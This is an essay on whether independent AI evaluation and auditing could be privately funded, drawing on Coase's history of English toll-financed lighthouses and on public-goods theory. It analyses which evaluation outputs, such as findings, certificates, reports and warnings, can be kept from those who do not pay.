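# Whether third-party AI evaluation can be privately financed like Coase's lighthouses

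## What is a public good, and what does an outside evaluator of AI produce?

Third-party AI evaluation is the assessment of an AI system or its developer by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. Evaluators measure what models can do, try to break their safeguards, and check whether companies keep their safety promises. The work takes skilled people and a lot of computing. Many who benefit from it, such as people a dangerous model might otherwise have harmed, will never hire an evaluator or read a report.

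A lighthouse guides every ship in sight, including ships whose owners have paid nothing, and for more than a century leading economists gave that as a reason for the state to supply it. In 1974, Ronald Coase answered them in *The Lighthouse in Economics* with a history of English lighthouses that private owners had built and run on fees from ships. Whether AI evaluation could support itself in a similar way depends first on what kind of good each service is.

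### Rivalry, excludability and the free rider

A good is rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. Bob and Sally can both listen to the same symphony, but they cannot both eat the same grain of rice. A good is excludable when the supplier can keep it from people who do not pay. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a street lamp cannot stop it shining on the neighbours. Economists call a good public when it is neither rival nor excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* includes national defence and clean air among its examples. A good can be public whoever supplies it. Private firms can produce public goods, and governments sell many private ones, such as electricity. Some goods have only one of the two properties. Fish in the open sea are rival but hard to fence off. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable because the cinema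 can require a ticket, but it is not rival because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest.

Textbooks usually credit the theory of public goods to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who gave it mathematical form in 1954. His definition rested on non-rivalry alone. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, by Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay, showed that the two-part definition came from another economist, Richard Musgrave.

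Whether a good or service is excludable depends on the technology and laws in place. Anyone with a radio could once pick up a broadcast, but digital technology has since made it possible to shut out listeners who don't pay. Cars are private goods partly because cheap locks and police who pursue thieves make it easier to keep them from people who haven't paid.

An invented case shows why all this matters for finance. Suppose a light on a headland would cost 100 a year to run, and twenty ships use the channel, each of them better off by 10 a year with the light than without it. No single owner would build it, since that would mean spending 100 to gain 10. But the same beam serves all twenty ships at once, and their gains come to 200, so the light is worth having. This is Samuelson's condition for a public good: provide it when the users' benefits add up to more than its cost. If *r* stands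 for the most that each user would pay and *c* for the cost, the condition is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ > *c*.

The test is different for a loaf of bread. Only one household can eat it, so some single buyer must value it at more than it costs to bake. Samuelson was mostly concerned with how much of a public good to supply, and that also depends on adding up everyone's benefits. It is worth making the lamp brighter as long as the ships' combined gain from the extra brightness exceeds the extra cost.

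If all twenty owners split the bill, each pays 5 and comes out 5 ahead. An owner who drops out comes out 10 ahead, provided the lamp stays lit, and the other nineteen owners' shares rise only from 5 to about 5.26. The next owner can make the same calculation. Once only ten are paying, each pays 10, which is all the light is worth to them, and if one more drops out, the rest pay more than they get. The lamp then goes out, and every owner is worse off than if all had paid. Someone who enjoys a good while leaving others to pay for it is a free rider, a term that the economist James Buchanan brought into public finance in 1964.

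A shipowner has reason to refuse to pay for a lighthouse only if he expects it to stay lit without his money. Musgrave recognized this in 1939, in a long footnote that Desmarais-Tremblay identifies as the first clear statement of the free-rider argument in English. The footnote concerned a *large* number of contributors, among whom one person's refusal to pay does not noticeably affect the service and brings no reprisals. Voluntary payment is more likely to work among twenty shipowners who know each other from the same port than among twenty million taxpayers.

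People also free ride less than pure self-interest would predict. In the standard laboratory game, each of, say, ten students receives €10 and privately decides how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. If everyone gives everything, each student leaves with €20. If one student gives nothing while the other nine give everything, that student leaves with €28. Purely self-interested players would therefore leave the pot empty, but in the experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, total contributions were usually between 40 and 60 per cent of the optimal amount. Contributions fell as the game went on, though never to zero, and rose when players could talk face to face. This evidence suggests that voluntary payment usually raises some money for a public good, but not enough.

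Asking each owner what the light is worth and charging accordingly does not solve the problem, because an owner who gains 10 has every reason to answer 2. In *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's writings on the subject, J. Daniel Hammond argues that this concealment is central to Samuelson's theory, that it causes both markets and voluntary public finance to fail, and that Samuelson never found a workable solution. The condition identifies which goods are worth providing but gives no method for discovering the *r*'s or collecting them.

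### Why economists reached for the lighthouse

John Stuart Mill used the lighthouse example in *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848. Nobody can make a ship at sea pay a toll when it uses the light, so Mill wrote that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit unless "indemnified and rewarded from a compulsory levy made by the state". Coase read that last clause as allowing private lighthouses if the state compelled ships to pay, though he admitted that the wording is ambiguous.

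Henry Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1883), claimed more narrowly that the benefits of a well-placed light may go largely to ships "on which no toll could be conveniently imposed". His claim allows for other lights and other ships where a toll would be convenient. Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* became the standard work on gaps between private and social benefit, took the example from Sidgwick to illustrate services to third parties who are hard to charge.

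Samuelson put the lighthouse in a footnote in the 1958 edition of his famous economics textbook, and by 1964 he had added an argument that earlier writers had not made. He thought that even if the keeper could identify every passing ship by radar and bill it, a price would still do harm, because one more ship costs nothing to serve. In the invented case, charging each of the twenty ships 5 covers the cost exactly. But the charge keeps away a twenty-first ship whose owner values the light at only 3, so a benefit of 3 is lost and no money is saved. Coase found "an element of paradox" in the position that government must provide the light because firms cannot charge for it, and that if firms could charge, they should not. The two objections are separate and need different answers. A means of collecting payment answers Mill's objection but not Samuelson's, which concerns the users whom a price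 turns away and applies to anything that costs almost nothing to share, including a written report.

Mill and Sidgwick both discussed lighthouses alongside the production of knowledge. Liberty Fund's *John Stuart Mill on Lighthouses* (2023) points out that Mill's sentence on lighthouses comes between remarks on scientific research and on voyages of exploration, whose findings may be of great public value without repaying whoever fitted out the ship. It concludes that Mill did not have commercial shipping in mind at all, which seems too strong for a sentence about "the security of navigation". Still, Mill plainly saw lighthouses and research as the same kind of problem. Sidgwick also listed scientific discoveries beside the lighthouse, but for a reason unrelated to tolls. Even if the discoverer could keep a discovery secret, a buyer could not tell beforehand whether it would be useful. AI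 evaluators produce knowledge, so they face both difficulties.

### What outside evaluators do

The most familiar part of the work is the capability test. An evaluator picks an ability that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and writes tasks that stand in for it. The evaluator then runs the model on the tasks and compares its score with a threshold. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, set such thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and a model that crosses one should get further safeguards. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without the model's help.

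The weak point of an evaluation is its use of a test as a proxy for the capability of concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, has described how outside reviewers look for this weakness. For example, a hacking exercise may test puzzle-solving rather than real offensive skill, and a set of questions about pathogens may measure only ordinary microbiology knowledge.

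Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, using the tricks a malicious user might try. One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a week without one proves only that the team did not find an attack with the time and access it had.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of auditing that covers the company as well as the model. Auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They may read governance records, interview staff, or confirm how much computing power went into training a model. The definition covers the whole organisation because a model can do damage without going on sale, for instance if somebody steals it.

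They also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first of four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Many of them work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in demand for audits, which makes their modest account of current practice more believable.

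Certification reduces all this to a pass or a fail, often with a mark that the company can display. A certificate needs an agreed standard, and frontier AI has few. The Forum acknowledged that prescribed standards for these assessments did not exist when it wrote, and that results are hard to compare because assessors design their tests differently.

### What comes out, and who uses it

Much of what an evaluator produces stays private. The evaluator tells the developer what went wrong so that it can be fixed before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by British and American government institutes that led to such fixes. Other work ends in a published report. When a report contains confidential material, they suggest giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. A certificate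 can serve a buyer who has no time to read the report or its summary. An evaluator who finds something alarming may also issue a public warning, which can reach people who have never heard of the evaluator.

Businesses use these outputs to decide whether to build on a model, investors to decide whether to fund its developer, and insurers to judge whether they can cover the harm it might cause. Policymakers need them to write rules and check compliance. The public mostly benefits indirectly, when a developer fixes a fault or a regulator steps in.

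Developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their confidential information, which may limit how far readers can rely on the published reports. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, for how fully they disclosed the background to the work. Most did reasonably well on what the evaluators had tested and how. Only three disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen or what they received for the work, and all three were developers' own documents. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that omits these details may still be sound, but its readers cannot tell whether the evaluator had a reason to be lenient.

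Developers also test their own models, and they know far more about them than an outside evaluator can learn in a few weeks. One argument for using outsiders is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Another is that colleagues who have worked closely together for a year may stop raising doubts. Outsiders who visit several companies can also compare them and carry good practices from one to the next.

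The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts much of this. It grants that outside evaluators can check whether internal results hold up, study the same question by other methods, and supply expertise that a company lacks. But it says they complement internal testing rather than replace it, and it leaves the developer to decide when to bring them in and how deep their evaluations go. A company would buy extra expertise for its own purposes anyway. Checking is harder to leave to the company's discretion, because it mainly benefits people outside the company, who have no other good reason to believe a developer's account of itself.

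Many people benefit from an outside evaluation of AI, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. One insurer can read a report without making it less useful to the next, and a repaired safeguard protects everyone the fault might have hurt, whether or not they helped pay to find it. Can private payers finance these evaluations when so many people would benefit without paying?

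## How were English lighthouses paid for?

Ships have paid for England's lighthouses since the early seventeenth century, and for about two hundred years much of the money went to private owners. Coase drew this history from parliamentary reports and the work of lighthouse historians. His critics accept most of the events he described but disagree with him about how much the owners depended on the state, which matters to anyone hoping to finance another service the same way.

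### Petitions, patents and tolls

Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, grew out of a medieval guild of seamen. Henry VIII chartered it in 1514, and for decades it mainly regulated pilotage (guiding ships through difficult waters) and supported poor sailors and their families. An Act of 1566 also let it set up seamarks, which at the time were mostly church steeples, houses and clumps of trees. It built lighthouses at Caister and Lowestoft in the early 1600s but was reluctant to risk its own money on more. In 1614 about three hundred shipmasters, owners and fishermen asked it for lights at Winterton, in Norfolk, and it seems to have done nothing. According to the World Lighthouse Hub's *The Business of Lighthouses*, it finally built a tower there in 1617, but two knights with a royal grant evicted it. By Coase's count, private individuals built at least ten lighthouses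 between 1610 and 1675.

A private builder bypassed Trinity House by petitioning the king. He collected signatures from shipowners and merchants, who stated that the light would help them and that they were willing to pay for it. If the king agreed, he issued a patent, a royal grant that allowed the builder to put up the light and charge ships a stated toll. Parliament later made similar grants by Act. In a 1618 petition for a light at the mouth of the Humber, for example, which survives in British History Online's *Transactions*, the petitioner offered the exchequer £6 13s 4d a year, agreed that the leading shipmasters should first certify the need, and asked for a charge on shipping like those at Dungeness and Winterton. Coase presumed that kings also used patents to reward people who had served them. Lord Grenville's diary supports this with a note that the way to get a lighthouse was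 to "watch the moment when the King is in good temper".

Ships paid for lighthouses when they reached port. An agent, commonly a customs officer, worked out from a ship's route which lights it must have passed and charged a toll for each one based on the ship's tonnage. At Spurn Point, on the Humber, the patent of 1675 set the toll at a farthing (a quarter of a penny) per ton. Three years later the Crown raised it to a halfpenny for English ships and a penny for foreign ones. A 200-ton ship that passed five lights, each charging a halfpenny per ton, would owe 500 pence, or a little over £2, for the voyage. Publishers later published books listing the lights on each route and their tolls.

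Trinity House eventually began obtaining patents itself and leasing the rights to private builders, who financed the towers and paid rent. This let it profit without spending anything. The best-known example is the Eddystone, a reef 14 miles off Plymouth, where Trinity House had said in 1665 that a lighthouse "could hardly be accomplished". In 1696 Henry Winstanley agreed to build one at his own expense in return for all the profits for five years and half of them for the next fifty. He had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000 when a storm destroyed the tower in 1703 and killed him. The next builders insisted on better terms, a 99-year lease at £100 a year with all the profits. Their wooden tower burned down in 1755, and the investors who by then held the lease hired the engineer John Smeaton to replace it in stone. Coase argued that the reef would have gone without a lighthouse for a long time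 if everyone had waited for people motivated only by the public interest.

### The buy-out

In 1820 England and Wales had 46 lighthouses. Trinity House ran 24 of them, and private individuals or organisations ran the other 22. These figures understate the private contribution, because Trinity House had acquired 12 of its lighthouses when their leases ran out. Coase estimated that private individuals had built 34 of the 46 and Trinity House only 11. By 1834 Trinity House had built or bought more lighthouses and held 42 of the 56 then standing. The other 14 were private.

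A House of Commons committee reported in 1834 that private lights were "heavily taxing the Trade of the country" for the benefit of a few favoured individuals, and an Act of 1836 gave Trinity House the power to buy them all. Trinity House had already spent about £74,000 buying back leases. The remaining lights cost just under £1.2 million, and four of them accounted for about nine-tenths of that: Skerries (£445,000), Spurn (£330,000), Smalls (£170,000) and Tynemouth (£125,000). The Smalls lease had 41 years to run, and the owners of the other three held their tolls in perpetuity. Samuelson joked that only an odd man would try to get rich from lighthouses, but several of these owners had done so. By 1842 the only private lights left in England were local ones serving particular harbours.

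Trinity House financed the purchase by borrowing against future light dues, so ships rather than taxpayers bore the cost. The dues fell only after 1848, when Trinity House had paid off the loans. In 1853 the government stopped it from spending surplus dues on pensions for old sailors and their families. A reform of 1898 put the dues into a General Lighthouse Fund, to be spent only on the lighthouse service, and stopped ships being charged according to the lights they had passed. When Coase wrote, a ship using a British port paid a rate per ton for each voyage, up to ten voyages a year in the home trade and six in foreign trade. Coase noted that Britain had never tried financing its lighthouses from general taxation.

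Coase used these rules to answer Samuelson's other objection, that a price turns away ships that would cost nothing to serve. Most ships made more voyages in a year than the dues covered, so an extra voyage added nothing to their dues. The dues were also small. They brought in £8.9 million in 1971–72, about 0.6 per cent of Coase's rough estimate of £1,400 million a year for running all the ships trading with Britain. He thought that any loss from the charge was trivial. He also argued that because the shipping industry paid for the lighthouses, the shipowners, insurers and cargo owners on the committee that reviewed the budget had reason to support a new light only if it was worth its cost. This argument is plausible, but Coase did not test it against a country that paid for its lighthouses out of taxes, and he admitted that he did not know how such systems worked in practice.

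### What Coase concluded

Coase's conclusions were narrower than people often assume. He wrote that the early history showed that "a lighthouse service can be provided by private enterprise", with the government's role limited to establishing and enforcing property rights in the lighthouse. He advised economists to stop using the lighthouse as an example of a service only government could provide. But he did not say that private lighthouses were better than public ones, and he left how best to organise and finance the service to more detailed studies.

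The tolls in Coase's account were compulsory, though readers have often thought he said that ships paid voluntarily. Econlib (2004) quotes the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko correcting a commentary in which lighthouse developers persuaded shipowners to sign up for "voluntary tolls". Coase never used that phrase, but Odlyzko found his language very ambiguous. The mistake is easy to understand, because in Coase's account shipowners did sign a petition declaring themselves willing to pay. But the patent that followed applied to every ship that the light was presumed to have helped, including ships whose owners had not signed.

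### How private were the private lights?

Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, argued that "private" and "government" were the wrong categories. He proposed a scale with five steps, on which the state does more at each one:

1. Private owners provide the service, and the state does not even enforce property rights or contracts.
2. Private owners provide it, and the state enforces property rights and contracts but does nothing more.
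3. Private owners provide it, while the state fixes the price, grants monopolies and makes users pay.
4. The state provides it and charges the users.
5. The state provides it out of general taxation.

An ordinary bakery belongs at step 2. Coase's remark about property rights suggests that the early lighthouses belonged there too, but Van Zandt put them at step 3. In his view, every lighthouse that has existed belongs at step 3, 4 or 5.

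Hansen (2015), in *Coase on Lighthouses and Economics*, defended Coase by arguing that neither Van Zandt nor later critics had shown that the lights worked differently from his description. Coase had himself reported the patents, the fixed tolls and the customs officers, and Hansen compares his lighthouses to private toll bridges. This is a fair defence of Coase as a historian, but Coase's description of the state's role still seems too modest. A baker's property right lets him withhold a loaf from someone who will not pay, whereas the holder of a lighthouse patent could demand money from a captain who knew the coast well and would rather have done without the light. That power is closer to a tax than to ordinary ownership, so a copy of the arrangement without it would be a different kind of business.

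The fixed toll also mattered more than Coase allowed. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that even if a lighthouse keeper could shut off the light when a non-payer approached, he would face one customer at a time, with no competition to settle the price. Coase mocked the idea of a keeper arguing with a captain while the ship drifted towards the rocks, and said that nobody in Britain had ever needed to negotiate. That was because the Crown or Parliament had already set the toll. Van Zandt counts this among the state's services to lighthouse owners, since an owner may find it hard to convince shipowners that he will never raise the price on a ship that has no alternative.

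Elodie Bertrand's *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (2006) adds that private owners needed official permission to build, answered to the Lord High Admiral and later to Trinity House, and had to replace a light that a storm destroyed. The same people collected dues for private owners and for Trinity House, and the Crown could enforce payment with fines or prison. In an order reproduced in British History Online's *Lighthouses*, members of the Privy Council, the king's council of ministers, addressed the Lord Mayor of London, the customs officers there and at Newcastle, and the officers of every haven and wharf where ships liable for the Winterton toll unloaded. Before Bertrand's paper appeared, the economist Peter Klein had reread Coase's article and found its argument weaker than he remembered (*Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?*, 2006). He thought it showed that user fees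 can pay for a public good, but noted that the fees were compulsory and that the owners held government-granted monopolies, which made them more like the East India Company than a free enterprise.

Two ventures on the north-east coast in the 1670s come close to testing whether compulsory tolls were necessary. Sir John Clayton obtained a patent for lights at five sites. He boasted to the Privy Council that 500 shipowners and merchants had promised to contribute, so the Council gave him no power to compel payment. He put his spending at more than £2,000, according to the Privy Council's *At the court at Whitehall*, a printed order of January 1677. According to the World Lighthouse Hub, only his two lights at Corton, in Suffolk, were ever lit. Admiralty charts marked the others as lighthouses "that hath no lights", and one of them, a chalk tower of 1674, still stands at Flamborough Head. According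 to Google Arts & Culture, voluntary dues from passing ships were too low to run it. Farther down the coast, Justinian Angell's 1675 patent for Spurn Point made the toll compulsory and had revenue officers collect it. Trinity House later had to pay £330,000 for that light.

The two men also differed in ways other than compulsion. Angell's family had bought off Trinity House with £80 a year, disguised as a gift to its charities, while Clayton faced its opposition. Many shipowners also preferred Trinity House's proposal for a uniform charge and may have refused him partly for that reason. But other patents of the period also allowed only voluntary collection, and the World Lighthouse Hub reports that very few shipowners paid anything. On this evidence, Bertrand was right that most of these businesses needed the state's power to make ships pay, and Coase passed over it too quickly.

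### Lights without compulsion

Some of Coase's critics nonetheless think lighthouses could have done without the state. Barnett and Block (2007), in *Coase and Van Zandt on Lighthouses*, agreed that Coase's examples were not free enterprise, but argued that genuinely private lighthouses had existed and that Van Zandt had overlooked them in his own evidence. They meant charitable lights, which they counted as private because nobody had to pay. *A History of the Spurn Lighthouses* traces the first English lighthouse to Walter de Godyton, who in 1323 built a chapel on the Isle of Wight and left money for a light as well as for masses for his family. The blog The Unbroken Window quotes Van Zandt on another chapel light, on Lantern Hill above the harbour at Ilfracombe in Devon.

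Charity avoids the free-rider problem when a single donor cares enough to pay for the whole light. It is less reliable when the keeper needs a steady income from many small gifts. Van Zandt describes a hermit at the mouth of the Humber who tried to run a light on charity. He soon found he needed a more certain income, so he got the mayor of Hull to ask the king for a grant to collect dues from every ship entering the harbour.

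Block and Barnett argued in a second article, *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses* (2008), that a lighthouse could have made a profit without compulsion, though they had not found a historical case. An owner could name the shipping lines that refused to pay, or a club of shipowners could build the light together. Ships might send in their schedules so that the keeper could turn off the lamp when only free riders were due. Insurers might charge more for ships that did not belong to the club.

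Leaving the lamp dark for free riders would have been difficult, because a sailing ship could hardly say in advance which night it would pass a headland, and the darkness might also wreck a paying ship that the wind had delayed. A club is more believable, at least on a route with few users, and Block and Barnett limit their claim for it to such cases. Insurance has the advantage that shipowners already want to buy it, so an insurer can make it more expensive to refuse to pay for the light while the lamp stays lit. But the argument shows only that voluntary lighthouses were conceivable. Clayton's unlit towers show how far promises could fall short, though they do not prove that a cleverer scheme would have failed.

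In *The lightship in economics* (2018), Candela and Geloso thought they had found a scheme that worked. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a ship with two lanterns on its mast at the Nore, a sandbank at the mouth of the Thames. Their patent covered only an invention, a method of telling one light from another, and gave them no right to collect tolls, so they left parchments in coffee houses and taverns near the Royal Exchange and the river, where shipowners could sign an agreement to pay. They charged sixpence a voyage for a ship under 100 tons, a shilling up to 200 tons and one shilling and sixpence above that. A 150-ton ship would pay 12 pence, compared with 75 pence at a lighthouse that charged a halfpenny a ton.

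Asking for subscriptions in advance can reduce free riding, because shipowners who expect the project to fail without them have a reason to sign. The coffee houses may have helped too. Merchants met there to do business, and one who broke his word in front of the others risked losing them as customers.

Trinity House petitioned against the lightship within two months, arguing that it alone had the right to set up lights and that the two men had no authority to collect money for one. The Crown cancelled their patent in the spring of 1732. The ship was still operating in December, when a newspaper reported that it had broken loose from its moorings. The following year Avery, who had bought out Hamblin, agreed to pay Trinity House £100 a year for a 61-year lease. Candela and Geloso concluded that the Nore light had been profitable without the state's help, and that Trinity House had prevented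 a market in coastal lights from developing.

The evidence that Trinity House blocked competitors is good. It had opposed an earlier proposal for a lightship on the same sandbank in 1679, and it moved against Avery and Hamblin when they were planning more lights at the Isles of Scilly and off the Norfolk coast. The evidence of profit is weaker. Candela and Geloso's study has no surviving accounts of what the lightship actually earned. They estimated that it would have earned about £675 a year in 1832 prices if every ship in the main trades had paid, compared with running costs of £298 to £345. Avery and Hamblin could therefore have covered their running costs by collecting about half of what was due, but nobody knows whether they did. They also had to recover the cost of the venture itself, which Avery put at £2,000, or nearly £3,500 in 1832 prices. That would have taken about ten years even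 if every ship had paid. These figures may understate how profitable the venture was. Avery may have exaggerated its cost while bargaining with Trinity House, the sum may include some running costs, and the revenue estimate leaves out the advance subscriptions. But the light ran on voluntary payments for only about two years, which is too short a time to show whether it could have made a profit.

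The Nore was also an unusually good place to try. Ships bound for London from the sea passed it, and many of their owners did business within a few streets of one another. A light at Scilly would have served ships from many ports, and their owners might never have met.

In *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?*, Candela and Geloso also argued that owners could have sold lighthouse services together with pilotage, docking or ballast, which a supplier can refuse to anyone who does not pay. Harbours were already doing something similar. In *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021) matched an Admiralty list of lights for 1831 with financial records collected by Parliament. Of the 90 lights they matched, harbour authorities ran 38 and Trinity House owned 39. Ships paid for the harbour lights through dues that also covered docks and piers.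 Among similar lights, those run by harbours cost 44 per cent less to maintain, perhaps because the same workers and materials served the docks.

This system, which Parliament left alone in 1836, is the best evidence that lighthouse services can be excludable in practice. A harbour can charge a captain who wants to come in and unload without proving that he used its light. The system is weaker evidence for a free market, since most of these authorities were public commissions that charged dues under local Acts of Parliament. Their lights also stood an average of only 3 kilometres from a port, so they do not show who would have paid for a light on a remote headland.

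### Brighter lamps

Theresa Levitt, a historian of technology, thinks distance from port explains why Coase and Mill disagreed. Her article *When Lighthouses Became Public Goods* (2020), which the blog Conversable Economist summarises and quotes at length, argues that they were describing different technologies. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century private lights mostly burned coal or candles and were visible for no more than about five miles. They were mainly useful near harbours, where arriving ships were easy to charge. Mirrors in the 1780s and Augustin Fresnel's lens in the 1820s each made lights more than ten times brighter. A state could then line a whole coast with lights, so that ships could see the next one before losing sight of the last. Many of these lights stood on empty shores where passing ships had no reason to stop. Levitt concludes that the lighthouse had become a public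 good by the time Mill wrote in 1848.

Levitt's conclusion that the market could not support the new lights is hard to square with the English record, though she is surely right that better lamps changed whom a lighthouse served. English owners had been charging for remote lights long before the new lenses. The Eddystone marked a reef 14 miles out to sea, and ships paid for it when they reached port. After 1836, ships went on paying this way for the whole network, including the brighter lights. The ships that didn't pay were mostly foreign ones that sailed past without calling at a British port. A longer beam helped more of them, but the authorities could still charge everyone else.

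She also points out that no private owner in England invested in a Fresnel lens, while France's government lighthouse commission hired Fresnel and rebuilt the country's coastal lights. But English private owners had little time to adopt the lens, because Parliament took away their lights about fifteen years after it appeared. The state also fixed their tolls per ton, so a brighter light would not have entitled them to charge more. They had not ignored earlier improvements. Dunn and colleagues cite an estimate that by 1823 between 80 and 90 per cent of British lights had adopted the improved oil lamp of the 1780s. In their data for 1831, private lights had an average range of 17.5 miles in ideal conditions, compared with 14.8 miles for Trinity House's lights.

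The new technology did make voluntary payment harder. A harbour light serves ships that are about to stop in port, where someone can ask them to pay, but a light visible from far out at sea also serves ships bound elsewhere. Owners of brighter lights therefore depended more on officials in distant ports to collect the toll.

### Complaints about the dues

Shipowners could not refuse to pay the tolls, but they complained about the price and quality of the lights. In 1623 James I halved the Dungeness toll of a penny a ton after several shipowners protested that the lighthouse's owner was neglecting the light. Two centuries later the complaints were mainly about money. Taylor's *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State* describes how tolls that patents had fixed when trade was small came to yield large profits as trade grew. Merchants argued that the dues discouraged foreign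 trade, and shipowners argued that they could not cut this expense when business was poor. At first the shipowners objected to high rates in general. Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament and the son of a shipmaster, then directed the criticism at private ownership.

The government also had a financial interest in the private lights. In 1822 a parliamentary committee advised the government to let the private leases expire, but the Treasury renewed the leases on six lights for another 21 years, which Hume called "little short of high treason". The renewals halved the tolls on four of the lights and gave the Crown half the profits from four and a share of the profits from the other two.

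The figures for 1831 support much of the complaint. Private lights charged an average of 0.71 pence a ton, compared with 0.40 for Trinity House. Private owners kept about 77 per cent of their revenue after maintenance and collection costs, while Trinity House kept 45 per cent. Maintenance costs were about the same for both once Dunn and colleagues allowed for the location and type of light, so they do not explain the higher tolls.

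Trinity House had an advantage in collecting the money. If each agent is paid a fixed yearly salary, *m* lighthouses with separate owners, each with its own agents at *n* ports, pay *m* × *n* salaries between them, while a single owner of all the lights pays only *n*. In practice the saving was much smaller, because agents took a percentage and could work for several owners at once. Collection cost private owners 10.9 per cent of revenue on average and Trinity House 8.6 per cent.

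Trinity House also charged more than it needed until the inquiry of 1822 put pressure on it to reduce its rates, so private ownership alone does not explain the high dues. Shipowners who thought a toll too high could not switch to another lighthouse, and they owed the money whether or not they wanted the service. Neither Trinity House nor the private owners therefore had much reason to charge less until someone with power over the tolls intervened.

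Coase's central example still holds despite his critics' objections, but in a more limited form. Private investors paid for most of England's early lighthouses, bore the losses when towers fell into the sea, and managed the lights for generations. But nobody has found an English coastal light that ran at a profit for long on voluntary payments. The owners got their money because ships had to stop at ports, where officials could make them pay a state-approved toll. AI evaluators hoping to finance themselves the same way would need a similar point where someone could make companies pay, and those companies would want someone with the power to keep the fees down.

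## Which benefits of an AI evaluation can be kept from those who do not pay?

An AI evaluator gets several products out of the same work and can withhold some of them from non-payers without anyone's help, whereas a lighthouse owner had only one service to sell and needed ports and officials to help him collect payment.

### Six products of an evaluation

Private findings are the easiest to sell, because the evaluator sends them to the developer under contract and a company that hasn't paid does not see them. They can be valuable even to a developer with a large testing staff. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders rerunning a developer's own tests, most often those with surprising results or with scores close to a danger threshold. The reruns can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or scores that shift when a prompt is slightly reworded. Another developer could learn from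 the same findings without using them up, so they are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a club good, excludable but not rival.

The contract covers only the findings, and the developer cannot charge strangers for the safety they gain from its repairs. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little AI safety partly because a company pays for its precautions but captures only part of the benefit. A developer will be more willing to buy findings about a coding tool that deletes its customers' files than about a fault that mainly hurts strangers.

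An evaluator can also withhold a certificate. If the certification mark is a registered trademark, a company cannot lawfully display it without permission. The company pays for the mark and is happy to let everyone else see it for free. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) explains that this gave makers of good devices a way to distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Certifying one company does not prevent others from being certified, but part of a certificate's value comes from rivals not having one, and that part shrinks as more companies qualify.

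A detailed report for customers is harder to protect. The evaluator can put it behind a password, but any buyer can pass it on, and other people can benefit without seeing it. Dranove and Jin cite an argument that someone who hasn't bought a restaurant guide can look for the restaurant with the long queue. A small firm choosing an AI model can likewise copy a large bank that has presumably read the report. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or to the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A leaked copy would soon be out of date, so customers would have some reason to subscribe to the updates.

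Once an evaluator publishes a result openly, it can no longer charge readers, and the result becomes a public good in the full sense, like the beam of a lighthouse. Private funding is still possible. Holcombe (1997), in *A Theory of the Theory of Public Goods*, points out that broadcasters have given programmes away and funded them with advertising, which they can refuse to companies that don't pay. An evaluator might publish some results free to attract paid work, but it would then have a reason to choose results that don't scare off potential clients.

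A public warning also reaches everyone, and restricting it would largely defeat its purpose. Suppose a model can find a way into a common type of hospital computer. A warning sent only to subscribing hospitals would leave other hospitals and their patients exposed, and an attacker might get into a subscriber's network through one of those hospitals.

New test methods are hard to keep exclusive because people who read about a method can use it. When the method is a general technique, such as a more reliable way to measure how much a model helps a beginner, the inventor loses from this but everyone else benefits, since the technique works equally well however many evaluators use it.

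Publishing a test's questions or attacks can make the test less useful. A red team might have 200 attacks, of which 60, or 30 per cent, get past a model's safeguards. Suppose it publishes half of them, including 30 that worked, and the developer blocks exactly those 30 without fixing the underlying weakness. The success rate on the full set falls to 15 per cent, but a new attack is as likely to work as before. One company's use of the test has made it less useful to everyone else, so the test is a rival good, unlike a lighthouse.

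Evaluators therefore have a reason besides money to keep their tests secret. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has classified outside assessments by whose secrets they protect. In some, the evaluators keep some of their own material private. His examples include the dangerous-capability tests run by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Secrecy keeps a test usable and lets evaluators withhold it from those who do not pay, but readers then have to trust a score without seeing the questions.

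### Which tests a developer buys

Suppose an evaluator offers a developer three tests of a new model for $1 million each. The first leads to a certificate that the model does not leak users' data. The certificate would bring the developer $3 million in extra profit from hospitals and banks, which would themselves be $2 million better off.

The second test checks whether the model can break into the control systems of water plants. There is a one-in-twenty chance that it can, in which case a public warning would let the plants prevent $1 billion of damage. On average, the test is worth $50 million to the plants and the people they serve, but nothing to the developer, who would not have to pay for the damage.

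The third leads to an impressive certificate that contains no useful information. The developer would gain $2 million in profit, all of it from a rival without the certificate.

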